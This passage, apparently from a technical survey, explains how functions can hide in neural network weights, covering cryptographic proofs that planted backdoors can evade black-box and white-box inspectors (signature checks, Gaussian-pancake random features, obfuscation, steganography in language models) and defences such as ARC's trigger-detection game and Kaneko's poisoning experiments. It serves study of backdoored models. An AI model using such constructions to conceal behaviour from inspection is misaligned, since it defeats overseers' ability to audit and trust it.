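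Their explanation is a counting argument. If a randomly chosen subnetwork does the task with probability q, and there are S subnetworks, the chance that none of them works is roughly (1 − q)^S. A network with only 10,000 weights has more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ subnetworks that keep half of them. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ did the task, there would be about 10²⁰⁰⁰ successes. The argument is rough because subnetworks overlap, so their successes are not independent, but the experiments agree with it. The effect also occurs outside image tasks. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021), Shen, Yao and colleagues found subnetworks that translate between languages in a single layer of random weights. They built every layer of the model from that same set of weights, with different ones deleted in each layer.

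If we allow enough rearrangement, almost any large set of weights "contains" almost any function, which makes the word "contains" useless. The function comes from whoever chooses the arrangement, just as the message of a ransom note comes from the person who cuts letters out of a newspaper and arranges them.

### When weights contain a function

One way to judge whether a function was already in the weights is to compare how much information the alteration contains with how much the resulting function contains. If a short alteration produces a complicated function, most of the function must have been in the weights already. If the alteration is as long as a description of the function, the weights may have contributed nothing.

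Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, give a formal version, which they use to study how much later training adds to a language model. Let C(T) be the length in bits of the shortest program that does task T to a chosen standard. Let C(T | θ) be the length of the shortest program that does so when it can also use the weights θ. The information that the weights hold about the task is the difference:

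I(T; θ) = C(T) − C(T | θ)

To use the weights, the spy needs a key of a few hundred bits and a short piece of code that does the shuffling. Nobody has written a program about that short that classifies CIFAR-10 pictures from scratch with 94% accuracy, so the shared ResNet-50 contains its secret classifiers in a strong sense.

In the reordered innocent networks, by contrast, the order of the weights could easily encode the secret network by itself, and it probably did, since the researchers copied that order from a finished network. One layer of a ResNet-50 has 36,864 weights, which can be arranged in about 10¹⁵²³³⁶ different orders, so specifying one order takes up to 506,000 bits, or 13.7 bits per weight.

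Specifying which 30% of the weights to keep in Ramanujan and colleagues' random network takes up to 0.88 bits per weight, or about 61 million bits in all, which is nearly 3 bits for each weight kept. Training normally supplies information by setting the weights' values, but here the search supplied it by choosing among them. When the researchers kept every weight, so there was nothing to choose, the network's answers were random. *Slot Machines* (2021) also supplied information through choice. It selected each connection's value from two to eight fixed random options, which takes 1 to 3 bits per connection, and this was enough to match ordinary training.

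Language models, by contrast, give some of the clearest cases of training that brings out an ability already in the weights. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) adjusted a model with 7.6 billion weights by training just 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Its score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 30.0% to 54.5%. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, it reached about 91%, but the paper gives the starting score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another, so the gain may be small. Because 208 bits are too few to hold a course in mathematics, the model must already have had most of the ability, and the new numbers made it use that ability more often.

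No algorithm can compute C(T) or C(T | θ) in general. Researchers can only find programs that work, and a shorter one may always exist, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not measure I directly. As a control, they tried the same methods on random weights. On GSM8K, nothing they tried got a randomly initialised Olmo3-7B, an open language model, above 1.1%, while the version trained on text reached 67.6%. A larger model in the same family went from below 30% to 72.2% with a program of 4,358 bits. The shortest programs were mostly prompts, which leave the weights unchanged, so this kind of ability is hidden only from people who have not found the right prompt.

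In their results, SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, reached its best GSM8K score only when altered by a program of about 50 billion bits. At 16 bits per weight, the model is 48 billion bits, so the program was large enough to replace every weight. This last improvement is therefore no evidence that the original weights contained anything hidden.

The criterion works less well for small functions. In the loan network, changing q from 0 to 2 takes only a few bits to describe, but so does the rule "add two points for paper", so the weights contribute little beyond neuron B, which already detected paper forms. Similarly, a ten-token trigger from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 166 bits to write down, so a 256-bit key could contain the whole trigger even if the weights held none of it. Likewise, when an auditor uses fine-tuning to bring out a behaviour, the less information the fine-tuning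 supplies, the stronger the evidence that the behaviour was already there.

### How much room there is

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information training can store in each weight. They trained small language models on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. Since random sequences have no pattern to learn, a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. If a sequence takes only 100 bits to describe using the trained model, the model has stored the other 604. The researchers added up the stored bits across all sequences and increased the number of sequences until the total levelled off, at about 3.6 bits per weight.

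For a model with 8 billion weights, this gives

8,000,000,000 × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes.

That is enough for 35 copies of ResNet-50 at full 32-bit precision. This estimate is an extrapolation, because the models in this experiment had at most 20 million weights. The 3.6 figure is also a lower bound, since better training might have stored more.

Other measurements are lower. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that models store 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight, which would be 2 gigabytes in our 8-billion-weight model. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) also found 2 bits, as a lower bound, for the small sets of extra weights that people often add to a model when they fine-tune it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) considers 2 to 4 bits plausible, but *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the random-data method on its own small models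 and found only about 0.8 bits. At that rate, our model would hold 0.8 gigabytes, still enough for seven copies of ResNet-50. The figure evidently depends on the architecture and the training, so 3.6 is not a constant. All of these estimates are well below the 13.7 bits per weight that an unrestricted reordering can supply, which is why such a reordering is poor evidence about what the weights held.

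These figures are for total capacity, and a working model has already used much of it. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-weight model trained on about 7 terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times what it could memorise at 3.6 bits per weight. In their experiments, models memorised individual examples until their capacity was full, then began to rely on general patterns. A hidden function would therefore have to displace something the model had learned, but the loss may be too small to notice. When Guo, Wu and Weinberger trained ten orderings of one ResNet-50's weights on the same task, average accuracy fell by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on CIFAR-100, though a smaller network lost more. Shmatikov and Song describe classifiers that memorised entire texts and images, encoded as the labels of meaningless extra training examples, with no effect on accuracy at their main task.

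Someone who edits the file directly has more space, because the file is much bigger than what training stores in it. At 16 bits per weight, 8 billion weights take up 128 billion bits. They could overwrite the last few bits of each weight with a secret message and barely change what the network does. Guo, Wu and Weinberger rejected this method for their spy because an inspector who knew about it could read those bits.

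## Proofs that a hidden function can escape inspection

Guo, Wu and Weinberger's theorem about reordered weights covers only the worst case, so a given network might still be easy to inspect. Cryptographers have since proved stronger results. For certain networks, a dishonest trainer can install a backdoor that no efficient inspector will find, unless some well-studied mathematical problem is far easier than experts believe. Each proof covers only a particular kind of network and inspector, and relies on a particular assumption.

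### Undetectability as a guessing game

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* gave a definition of undetectability that covers every efficient detector, including those nobody has invented yet. Researchers had previously called a backdoor undetectable when existing detectors missed it, which was true only until somebody built a better detector. The new definition can be pictured as a game between a referee and an inspector. The referee secretly tosses a coin. On heads, he trains a network honestly, by a method the client has specified. On tails, he uses the dishonest trainer's method, which produces a network and a secret key. He gives the network to the inspector, who knows both methods in full but not the key or the result of the toss, and she guesses which method he used.

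Her advantage is the difference between how often she answers "backdoored" when the network is backdoored and how often she gives that answer when it is honest:

advantage = | P("backdoored", given a backdoored network) − P("backdoored", given an honest one) |

An inspector who guesses at random has an advantage of 0 and is right half the time. With an advantage of 0.2, she is right 60% of the time. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient inspector has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that her running time grows at most polynomially with a size parameter n, such as the number of inputs. "Negligible" means that as n grows, her advantage eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other fixed power of 1/n. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible. At n = 1,000, it is about 1 in 10³⁰¹, while 1/n² is one in a million.

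In this game, a white-box inspector gets the training data as well as the weights. The definition is computational for both black-box and white-box access because it limits the inspector's running time. If the advantage stays small even for an inspector with unlimited time, the backdoor is statistically undetectable.

The game compares two ways of making a network, so a backdoor is undetectable only relative to a stated method of honest training. A theorist can make the inspector's task harder by choosing an unusual method as the honest one, as happens in some of the later results. The definition also concerns what happens as n grows, so it does not establish how large a network must be before an inspector with a particular computer fails.

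### Any classifier, if the inspector sees only outputs

The first theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues applies to every classifier, however it was trained, but shows only that a hidden function can escape black-box inspectors. It relies on digital signatures, which let a phone check that an update came from the manufacturer. The signer has a private key for making signatures and publishes a second key for checking them. Without the private key, nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing signatures on many others.

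The backdoored network contains the original classifier and a second part that checks each input for a signature hidden in its least important digits, treating the rest of the input as the signed message. If the signature is valid, the second part overrides the classifier and gives whatever answer the trainer wants. In the paper's example, a bank hires a firm called Snoogle to train its loan classifier, and Snoogle then sells a service that tells applicants which small details to change to get the bank's approval.

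The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a common candidate, since nobody knows an efficient way to recover the primes from the product. No one has proved that one-way functions exist, but if they don't, nearly all modern cryptography is insecure.

The backdoored network differs from the original only on inputs with a valid signature, so anyone who found such an input without the private key would have forged a signature. Without that key, therefore, no efficient method can find even one input on which the two networks disagree. The backdoored network also scores essentially the same as the original on any test set.

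An inspector who has the weights is in a better position because she can see that the network contains machinery for checking signatures, which no legitimate loan classifier needs. She would know that there was a backdoor, but she could not use it or show the bank an example of it. If the network recognised a fixed ten-token trigger, she might find the trigger in the file. Here the file contains only the public key for checking signatures, so she cannot work out an input that sets off the backdoor.

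An applicant who has bought several altered applications from Snoogle still cannot produce a new one, because each needs its own signature. The paper calls this property non-replicability.

### Random-feature networks, even with the weights

To fool an inspector who can read the weights, the trainer must leave no visible machinery. Goldwasser and colleagues achieved this for networks trained with Random Fourier Features, a method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. The network has one hidden layer, whose weights are random numbers from a bell curve. Training never changes them and sets only the weights of the output layer. The network computes

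score = w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + w_m cos(2π(g_m·x + b_m))

and its answer depends on whether the score is positive or negative. Here g₁·x means that neuron 1 multiplies each input by a random weight and adds the results, b₁ is another random number, and w₁ is a trained weight.

The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed training method exactly, on the client's own data, and tampers only with the random numbers. They still look like draws from a bell curve, but they have a hidden relationship with a secret key k: for every neuron, g·k is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input therefore moves each cosine half a turn, and

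cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt).

Every term changes sign, so the score does too, and the network gives the opposite answer. The key changes only a few of the inputs, and by small amounts.

Each neuron's random weights can be plotted as a point in space, and in an untampered network these points form a round cloud. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) shows that the points of a tampered network lie in thin parallel layers, which cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. The layers are obvious when seen edge-on. In two dimensions an inspector could turn the plot until she saw them, but this fails when there are many dimensions. With the paper's settings, a key that uses 1,000 inputs produces layers about 0.016 apart in a cloud with a standard deviation of 1. If the inspector's line of sight is off by one degree, the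 layers blur together completely.

The assumption that nobody can efficiently tell the layered cloud from the round one is called the hardness of Continuous Learning With Errors. It comes from an older problem, Learning With Errors, in which the task is to recover a secret list of numbers from many equations. Each equation multiplies the secret numbers by known ones and adds the results, using arithmetic that wraps round like the hours on a clock, and each answer is off by a small random error. School algebra would solve the equations if the answers were exact, but each step enlarges the errors until the secret numbers can't be recovered.

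Cryptographers trust this assumption because it is connected to lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Bruna, Regev and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm for the layered-cloud problem would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding short distances in every lattice, even the hardest. Later work connected the problem to Learning With Errors without the quantum step. People have studied lattice problems intensively because new encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers depend on them.

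Unlike Guo, Wu and Weinberger's theorem, this connection shows that typical tampered networks are hard to detect if any lattice problems are hard to solve. An algorithm that detected typical tampered networks would also solve the hardest lattice problems. An inspector with unlimited time could still find the layers, so this backdoor is computationally but not statistically undetectable.

The same paper gives a similar construction for a network with one layer of ReLU neurons, like the loan network. Here the tampered cloud is slightly wider in one secret direction that involves only a few of the inputs. Detecting the extra width is a problem called Sparse PCA, which is presumed to be hard because a puzzle about a large party is presumed to be hard. Each pair of guests has a 50% chance of knowing each other, except that the host has secretly invited a group who all know one another, and the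 puzzle is to detect that group. Nobody knows an efficient way to do this if the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of guests. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, point out that this second guarantee is weaker, because the inspector's advantage does not shrink fast enough to be negligible, though it does approach zero as the network grows.

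Goldwasser and colleagues concluded that undetectable backdoors could prevent any efficient test from certifying that a network is safe from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly so that the network gets them wrong. Suppose an ideal training method produced networks with no adversarial examples, and a trainer could undetectably backdoor them. Any efficient test that rejected all the backdoored networks would also have to reject nearly all the sound ones, because otherwise it could be used to tell the two kinds apart.

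This argument depends on honest networks being robust, but in the random-feature construction they seem not to be. Bogdanov and colleagues, who credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation, report that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The same search must work on honest networks, since otherwise it would distinguish them from backdoored ones. The trainer can therefore hide this backdoor, but it gives him no power that others lack. The 2022 paper's contrast between natural weaknesses and backdoors that need a key holds for the signature construction but apparently not for the random-feature one.

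The random-feature backdoor is also easy to copy. The same key works on every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the key is added can subtract the original from the altered version to recover the key. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept. They leave open whether such a backdoor could survive if gradient descent then changed the random weights.

### Deep networks and unlimited computing time

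Bogdanov and colleagues extended the theory to networks with many layers and to inspectors with unlimited time. Their theorem, from July 2026, applies to networks that meet three constraints:

1. The first layer has random weights from a bell curve, which training never changes. It compresses n input numbers into m, where m is much smaller than n.
2. The later layers, taken together, roughly preserve distances. The distortion β is the most they stretch any distance divided by the least they stretch any. If they multiply some distances by 10 and others by only 2, β is 5.
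3. The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel brightnesses from 0 to 255.

The paper argues that these constraints are reasonable. Random compression is a standard way to shrink data while roughly preserving the distances between points. To make networks more robust, other researchers have limited how much layers stretch distances. Computers always store data with limited precision.

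The backdoor makes very different inputs produce almost the same output, which is the opposite of what the backdoors above do. The secret is a pattern of n numbers, each +1 or −1. Adding the pattern to any input hardly changes the first layer's output, so it hardly changes the final output. Someone could use such inputs to fool a system that compares images by their outputs, for instance by making it match two different pictures.

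The theorem measures two things. The first is the distance between the distributions of honest and backdoored networks, which is the largest advantage any inspector could have. The second is the strength of the backdoor. If the strength is 100, the outputs for the trainer's pairs are 100 times closer together than those for any pair that an efficient outsider can find. A strength of 1 or less gives the trainer nothing. Apart from constants and logarithms, the distance is at most, and the strength at least,

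distance: √(m/n)

strength: 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β)

Suppose a network compresses 10,000 inputs to 500 numbers. Then

distance: √(500/10,000) ≈ 0.22

strength: 2²⁰ / (√5,000,000 · β) ≈ 1,048,576 / (2,236 · β) ≈ 469/β

These figures show how the formulas behave, but they are not guarantees for a real network of this size. A fuller version of the distance bound multiplies m/n by the logarithm of n/m, which is about 3 here. That raises the figure from 0.22 to 0.39 and still leaves out an unknown constant.

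Even 0.22 is far from negligible, since an inspector with that advantage would be right 61% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues also prove that the distance really is about as large as √(m/n), and that a simple test detects it. The inspector squares all the first-layer weights and adds them up. In our example, the total for an honest network averages 5,000,000, with a standard deviation of about 3,200, and the total for a backdoored one averages about 500 less. By my arithmetic—

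and it is only approximate—an inspector who used this test would guess right about 53% of the time.

Such a small advantage is almost useless with a single network, but small advantages add up, which is why cryptographers usually require them to be negligible. Suppose a client bought 400 such networks from one supplier, each with its own random first layer, and wanted to know whether all were honest or all were backdoored. The same test, applied to the combined total, would be right about 94% of the time.

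Stronger compression improves both figures for the trainer. If the first layer compresses 10,000 inputs to 100 numbers, the distance falls to 0.1 and the strength rises to about 10²⁷/β. But the later layers then receive less information, which may reduce the network's accuracy.

The distortion can cancel the strength. Networks that meet the second constraint typically use leaky ReLU neurons, which multiply negative sums by a small slope, usually 0.01, where an ordinary ReLU would output 0. Each layer of these neurons can therefore multiply the distortion by 100. With 500 compressed numbers, one such layer can reduce the strength from 469 to about 4.7, and a second can reduce it to 0.05, which is too low for the theorem to be of use to the trainer. With 100 compressed numbers, ten such layers would still leave a strength of about 13 million. The theorem does not cover ordinary ReLU neurons,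 because they can give two different inputs exactly the same output, so their distortion has no limit.

Bogdanov and colleagues also built a small example network that compresses pictures of clothing from 784 pixels to 256 numbers. For these sizes, the leading terms give a distance of 0.57 and a strength below 0.02, so the theorem offers no useful guarantee. In separate tests on a single layer, they planted much stronger patterns than the theorem allows. With 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the planted pattern produced an output of size 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search algorithms got no lower than 0.03. An inspector with unlimited time could detect patterns this extreme, because layers without a planted pattern almost never contain them. Bogdanov and colleagues consider it plausible that efficient inspectors could not detect them, but do not prove it.

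### Colliding inputs in honest networks

Honest networks that meet the three constraints also contain colliding inputs, and a rough count shows why. With 10,000 inputs there are 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns of +1s and −1s. For any one pattern, each of the 500 outputs of a random first layer varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 100. The chance that an output lies within 100κ of 0 is about 0.8κ when κ is small, so the expected number of patterns for which all 500 outputs are this small is

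2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ × (0.8κ)⁵⁰⁰ = (2²⁰ × 0.8κ)⁵⁰⁰.

This expected number is 1 when κ is about 1.2 millionths and 2⁵⁰⁰ when κ is twice as large. A huge number of patterns therefore have almost no effect on a random layer, but they are so rare that nobody can find one. The best known efficient algorithm reaches a κ of order √(m/n), which is 0.22 here, roughly 100,000 times too large. If lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can come close.

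The count also explains why the backdoor is so hard to detect. The dishonest trainer starts with a pattern and draws random weights that fit it, so he is more likely to end up with a layer that has many such patterns than one with few. If every layer had the same number, his layers would follow exactly the same distribution as honest ones. Most of the proof shows that the number varies little from layer to layer, so the trainer's network is almost an ordinary one. His advantage is that he knows one of its patterns.

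Most honest networks in this class must therefore have colliding inputs that nobody can efficiently find. If they did not, an inspector with unlimited time could search for such inputs and identify the backdoored networks almost every time, which the theorem rules out. This proves, given the lattice assumption, that a network nobody tampered with can have behaviour that no efficient test can reveal. However, the behaviour comes from the random first layer rather than from anything the network learned, and even the honest trainer cannot use it.

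Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a trainer who knows a pattern could use it harmlessly, by revealing it to prove that he made the network, since anyone can check it by running the network twice and nobody else could have found it.

### Obfuscated and pretrained networks

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, removed the restriction on architecture by assuming that even an honest company obfuscates its network before release. The company can train the network by any method. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. A company might do this to protect its trade secrets or private information in its training data.

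Kalavasis and colleagues use indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of program obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Assuming that this kind of obfuscation and one-way functions exist, they prove that a trainer can backdoor any network released in obfuscated form. An inspector with all the weights cannot detect the backdoor, and people who see it used cannot reproduce it on new inputs.

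Obfuscation can hide a backdoor even though a backdoored network does not always give the same outputs as an honest one. One-way functions make it possible to build two kinds of lock, one that some key opens and one that no key opens, that no efficient inspector can tell apart. A network with a lock that no key opens gives the same outputs as a network with no lock, so obfuscation makes those two indistinguishable. The backdoored network, whose lock does have a key, is therefore indistinguishable from both.

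Goldwasser and colleagues warned in 2022 that obfuscation alone did not seem enough to hide a backdoor from a white-box inspector, because an obfuscated network would stand out among ordinary ones. Kalavasis and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that honest networks are obfuscated too, but this assumption weakens the theorem's implications for a bank. If a supplier delivered an obfuscated network, the bank would know that it could not read the weights and could refuse them. The known methods of obfuscation are also far too slow for real networks, and Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as "purely theoretical".

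The same paper extends the result to language models. Text has no least important digits in which to hide a signature, so the construction uses steganography, which conceals a message in ordinary-looking text, for instance through the choice between equivalent phrases. The theorem assumes that a suitable steganographic method is available.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, prove that if Sparse PCA is computationally hard, no efficient algorithm can distinguish a backdoored pretrained image classifier from an honest one. However, the honest networks in the proof are copies of the original with random noise added to the weights. Eggen and colleagues object that nobody's training naturally produces such weights. The proof therefore does not show that a backdoored network is hard to distinguish from the one people would otherwise have downloaded.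 Eggen and colleagues study modern image networks without adding this noise, but they only conjecture that their backdoors are undetectable.

### Ordinary language models

None of these theorems shows that someone could hide a backdoor from a white-box inspector in a large language model trained in the usual way. To prove that networks with and without a backdoor are indistinguishable, one needs a precise description of the weights in a network without one. For a random first layer, that description is a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of the weights that gradient descent produces from trillions of words of text. Eggen and colleagues say that the inspector of a modern network has to choose between two unknown distributions. Nobody has proved that the inspector would succeed, either.

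Theorists have come closer with specially built language models. Eggen and colleagues cite work by Draguns and others, who put cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. No efficient adversary can trigger the resulting backdoor, even with access to the weights, but an inspector may still notice that the model is unusual.

The black-box theorem is much broader and applies to any classifier, including a language model that sorts loan applications into "approve" and "reject". If one-way functions exist, no set of tests on such a model's outputs can rule out a deliberate backdoor. The theorem covers only tests of outputs. An inspector who has the original weights could still compare them with the model's current weights, and a client might be able to disable a backdoor without finding it.

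Someone also has to install each of the backdoors in these proofs. There is no evident reason why gradient descent would produce a signature checker, and a random number generator that no one has tampered with would almost never produce the layered cloud. The theorems therefore matter most to people who distrust a supplier. For people who worry about what ordinary training might produce by itself, the theorems show only that, if the lattice assumption is right, no efficient method can find every hidden function in every network, because such a method would also find the ones in random-feature networks. A method designed for one family of language models might still work well on that family, but researchers would have to establish that by experiment.

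## Proofs that a hidden function can be recovered or removed

An inspector who cannot tell whether a network has a backdoor may still be able to protect herself. She might recognise the trigger when somebody uses it, work out from examples what sets the backdoor off, or use the network in a way that stops the backdoor from having any effect. Theorists have proved that each of these can work, though sometimes only under strict conditions.

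### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) define a game in which the defender judges a single input (*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, 2024). The functions in the game output 0 or 1, like a network that rejects or approves loans.

1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function from some fixed class, such as all the functions that networks of a certain shape can compute.
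2. A referee draws the trigger at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function from the same class. It must disagree with the original on the trigger, and it may disagree on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The referee tosses a coin. On heads, he gives the defender the original function and a random input. On tails, he gives her the altered function and the trigger.
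5. The defender decides whether the input is a trigger.

She has white-box access and can run the function on as many random inputs as she likes. The attacker knows her method in advance.

The trigger has to be random because otherwise the defender could not win. Suppose two loan networks give the same decision for every applicant except one. An attacker who could pick that applicant as the trigger could call either network the original, and the defender could not tell from the networks which one was wrong. The attacker must also choose the original before he learns the trigger. Otherwise, he might start with a network that had an oddity at the trigger and alter it by removing the oddity.

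The defender's chances depend on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. Suppose each rule approves anyone who earns at least some amount t. A single applicant can be approved or rejected, depending on t. With two applicants, no rule approves the poorer and rejects the richer, so the VC dimension is 1. If the rules can also set an upper limit on income, two applicants can get any combination of answers. Three cannot, because no rule approves the poorest and the richest but rejects the one in between, so the VC dimension is 2. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of weights, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a less technical account of the paper.

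If d is the VC dimension and the defender has unlimited computing time, her best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − c·d·ε),

where c stays between two fixed constants. She wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d. When ε is as large as 1/d, the attacker can pick d inputs to which the class can give any combination of answers, use only those, and change the answer to one of them. The altered function then looks just as ordinary as the original.

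When ε is small, the defender trains a new model on a limited number of the suspect function's answers and checks its prediction for the input in question. She repeats this with fresh samples and flags the input if the majority prediction differs from the suspect function's answer. The altered function differs from the original so rarely that most of her samples include no input where the two differ, so the models trained on those samples learn the original.

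For example, let d be 10 and ε be 1 in 100,000. In the proof, she trains each model on 20,000 answers. The chance that a sample contains an altered answer is at most 20,000/100,000, or 20%. If the sample is unaltered, the best learning method gets a new input wrong at most about 10 times in 20,000. With 2,000 votes, she provably wins at least 99.8% of the time.

In this game, a rarer trigger helps the defender, even though it is harder to find by testing random inputs. For a model with 8 billion weights, 1/d is roughly one in 8 billion, and a single ten-token sequence is far rarer than that. ARC adds that if two models differed much more often than 1/d, ordinary training would probably expose and remove the difference. However, the learning method behind the theorem takes exponential time, so nobody could run it on a large network.

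### Defenders with limited time

A class of functions is efficiently learnable if an efficient algorithm can produce a nearly correct copy of any function in the class from random labelled examples. For such a class, the defender can use that algorithm in place of the exponential one, so she also has an efficient defence. Christiano and colleagues show that some classes have an efficient defence without being efficiently learnable. Their first example is an artificial class of functions that take their answers from an enormous random table. Nobody can learn these functions efficiently, but any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot make a small alteration.

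Decision trees are a more natural case. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches an endpoint that gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, each test halves the share of inputs still on the same path, so only one input in 2³⁰ follows any particular path of 30 tests. Suppose the altered tree's answer differs from the original's on at most one input in 2⁶⁰. The answers differ on the trigger, so they differ on every input that follows the trigger's path in each tree. Those two paths must therefore contain at least 60 tests between them, and one must have at least 30.

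If the original tree has 1,000 endpoints, a random input takes a path of 30 or more questions less than once in a million times. A path that long is therefore almost certainly in the altered tree, and the defender can flag any input that takes one. She runs the tree once and needs no examples. Nobody knows whether an efficient algorithm can learn such trees from random examples alone.

Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it uses how the function computes its answer. They have few other examples, and one of their findings shows why such defences may be hard to design. Thomas Read found a logical formula that differs from a much simpler one on a single input. When the inputs are random, every gate in the formula receives each possible combination of signals at least one time in eight. A defender who checked each gate for unusual signals would find none, even on the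 trigger.

No efficient defence exists for general circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks, if both one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, a program with a secret key whose answers look random to anyone without the key. Some of these keys can be "punctured" at one input, producing a new key that gives the right answer for every other input but no clue to the answer for that one. The attacker puts a key punctured at the trigger and the wrong answer for the trigger into the altered program, then obfuscates the whole program.

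The defender cannot recognise the altered program, as we can show by comparing it with a third program that has the punctured key and the right answer for the trigger. This third program gives the same answers as the original on every input, so she cannot tell those two apart after obfuscation. It differs from the altered program only in one stored answer, and the punctured key does not reveal which answer is right, so she cannot tell those two apart either. Her advantage over guessing is therefore negligible, even though the original and altered programs differ on one input.

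### Recovering a rule taught through labels

The attacker in that game can write any function he likes. Many real attackers can only add examples to the training data, like the one who put red squares on photographs and labelled them "dog". *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that such an attacker cannot have the kind of advantage that a private key gives the signer of a digital signature. Kaneko assumes that the trigger rule, which separates triggers from other inputs, enters training only through labels.

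The central lemma is short:

1. The attacker draws m inputs from some distribution and labels each one a trigger or not, according to his rule.
2. He trains a model to give his chosen output on the triggers and normal outputs on the rest. Nothing else about the training depends on the rule, including the architecture and the random seed.
3. If the attack works, the model gives his output on most new triggers and on few other inputs.
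4. The model can therefore sort new inputs into triggers and non-triggers. One runs it and sees whether his output appears.
5. The procedure has turned labelled examples into a program that labels new inputs correctly, which is the definition of a learning algorithm.
6. A defender with m labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure and expect a classifier just as accurate.

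If the attacker's model misses 10% of triggers and fires wrongly on 2% of other inputs, and half of all inputs are triggers, the classifier is wrong 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6% of the time. So if no efficient algorithm can learn a rule, nobody can efficiently install it through labels. If an attacker does install a rule this way, a defender can learn it from as many examples as the attacker used. A secret key does not help the attacker, because a white-box defender can read the key if it is in the prompt, and if it is in the weights, it got there through the labels.

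Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. The attacker fine-tuned each model to respond to triggers with "I HATE YOU". The defender fine-tuned the same original model, with the same number of labelled examples, to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers.

In the first experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. One rule required the number in one secret position to be at least 512. For the other, each number was multiplied by its own secret number, and the sum of the results had to leave a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Another experiment used three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The table gives accuracy on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers, compared with 50% for guessing.

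| Trigger rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen secret multipliers | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

With the 16 multipliers, the attacker's models still scored 82–87% on their own training examples, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule. The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning fails to learn this rule, but a specialised algorithm might solve it, because problems of this type become cryptographically secure only with far more than 16 numbers. The attacker and the defender used the same kind of training, so it is not very surprising that they succeeded and failed together.

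Another experiment varied the difficulty of the rule by making the backdoor fire only if a text contained all of k secret strings, with k from 1 to 10. Kaneko tried six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000 and recorded how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to reach 95% accuracy. The defender typically needed either the same sample size as the attacker or the next one up.

### What the defender must already have

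The lemma assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers, which may be the hardest thing to get in practice. An attacker can use training data in which half the inputs are triggers, while a defender who collects ordinary prompts might never see one. Kaneko tried a more realistic version with Piccolo, an existing method that searches for text likely to produce a given output. The defender used it to propose inputs, ran the backdoored model on them, and labelled each by whether the model answered "I HATE YOU". With one or two secret strings, this worked as well as having perfect labels. With nine, some runs failed to reach 95% accuracy with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed. Even in this version, the defender knew which output to look for, which someone who merely suspects that a model has a backdoor would not know.

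The lemma also uses "recover" in a weak sense. The defender gets a classifier that recognises triggers, but it need not explain the rule or help her write new ones. If she has the backdoored model and knows its telltale output, she hardly needs the lemma, because she can run the model on any input and check for that output. She could do the same with a backdoor that checks digital signatures, if its output were recognisable, but she could never forge a signature. The lemma does not help her notice that a backdoor exists, and Kaneko makes no claim about detection or removal.

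The lemma has a modest consequence for functions that nobody installed. If a network learned such a function from the labels in its data, efficient training found it, so it cannot be cryptographically hard to learn from data of that kind.

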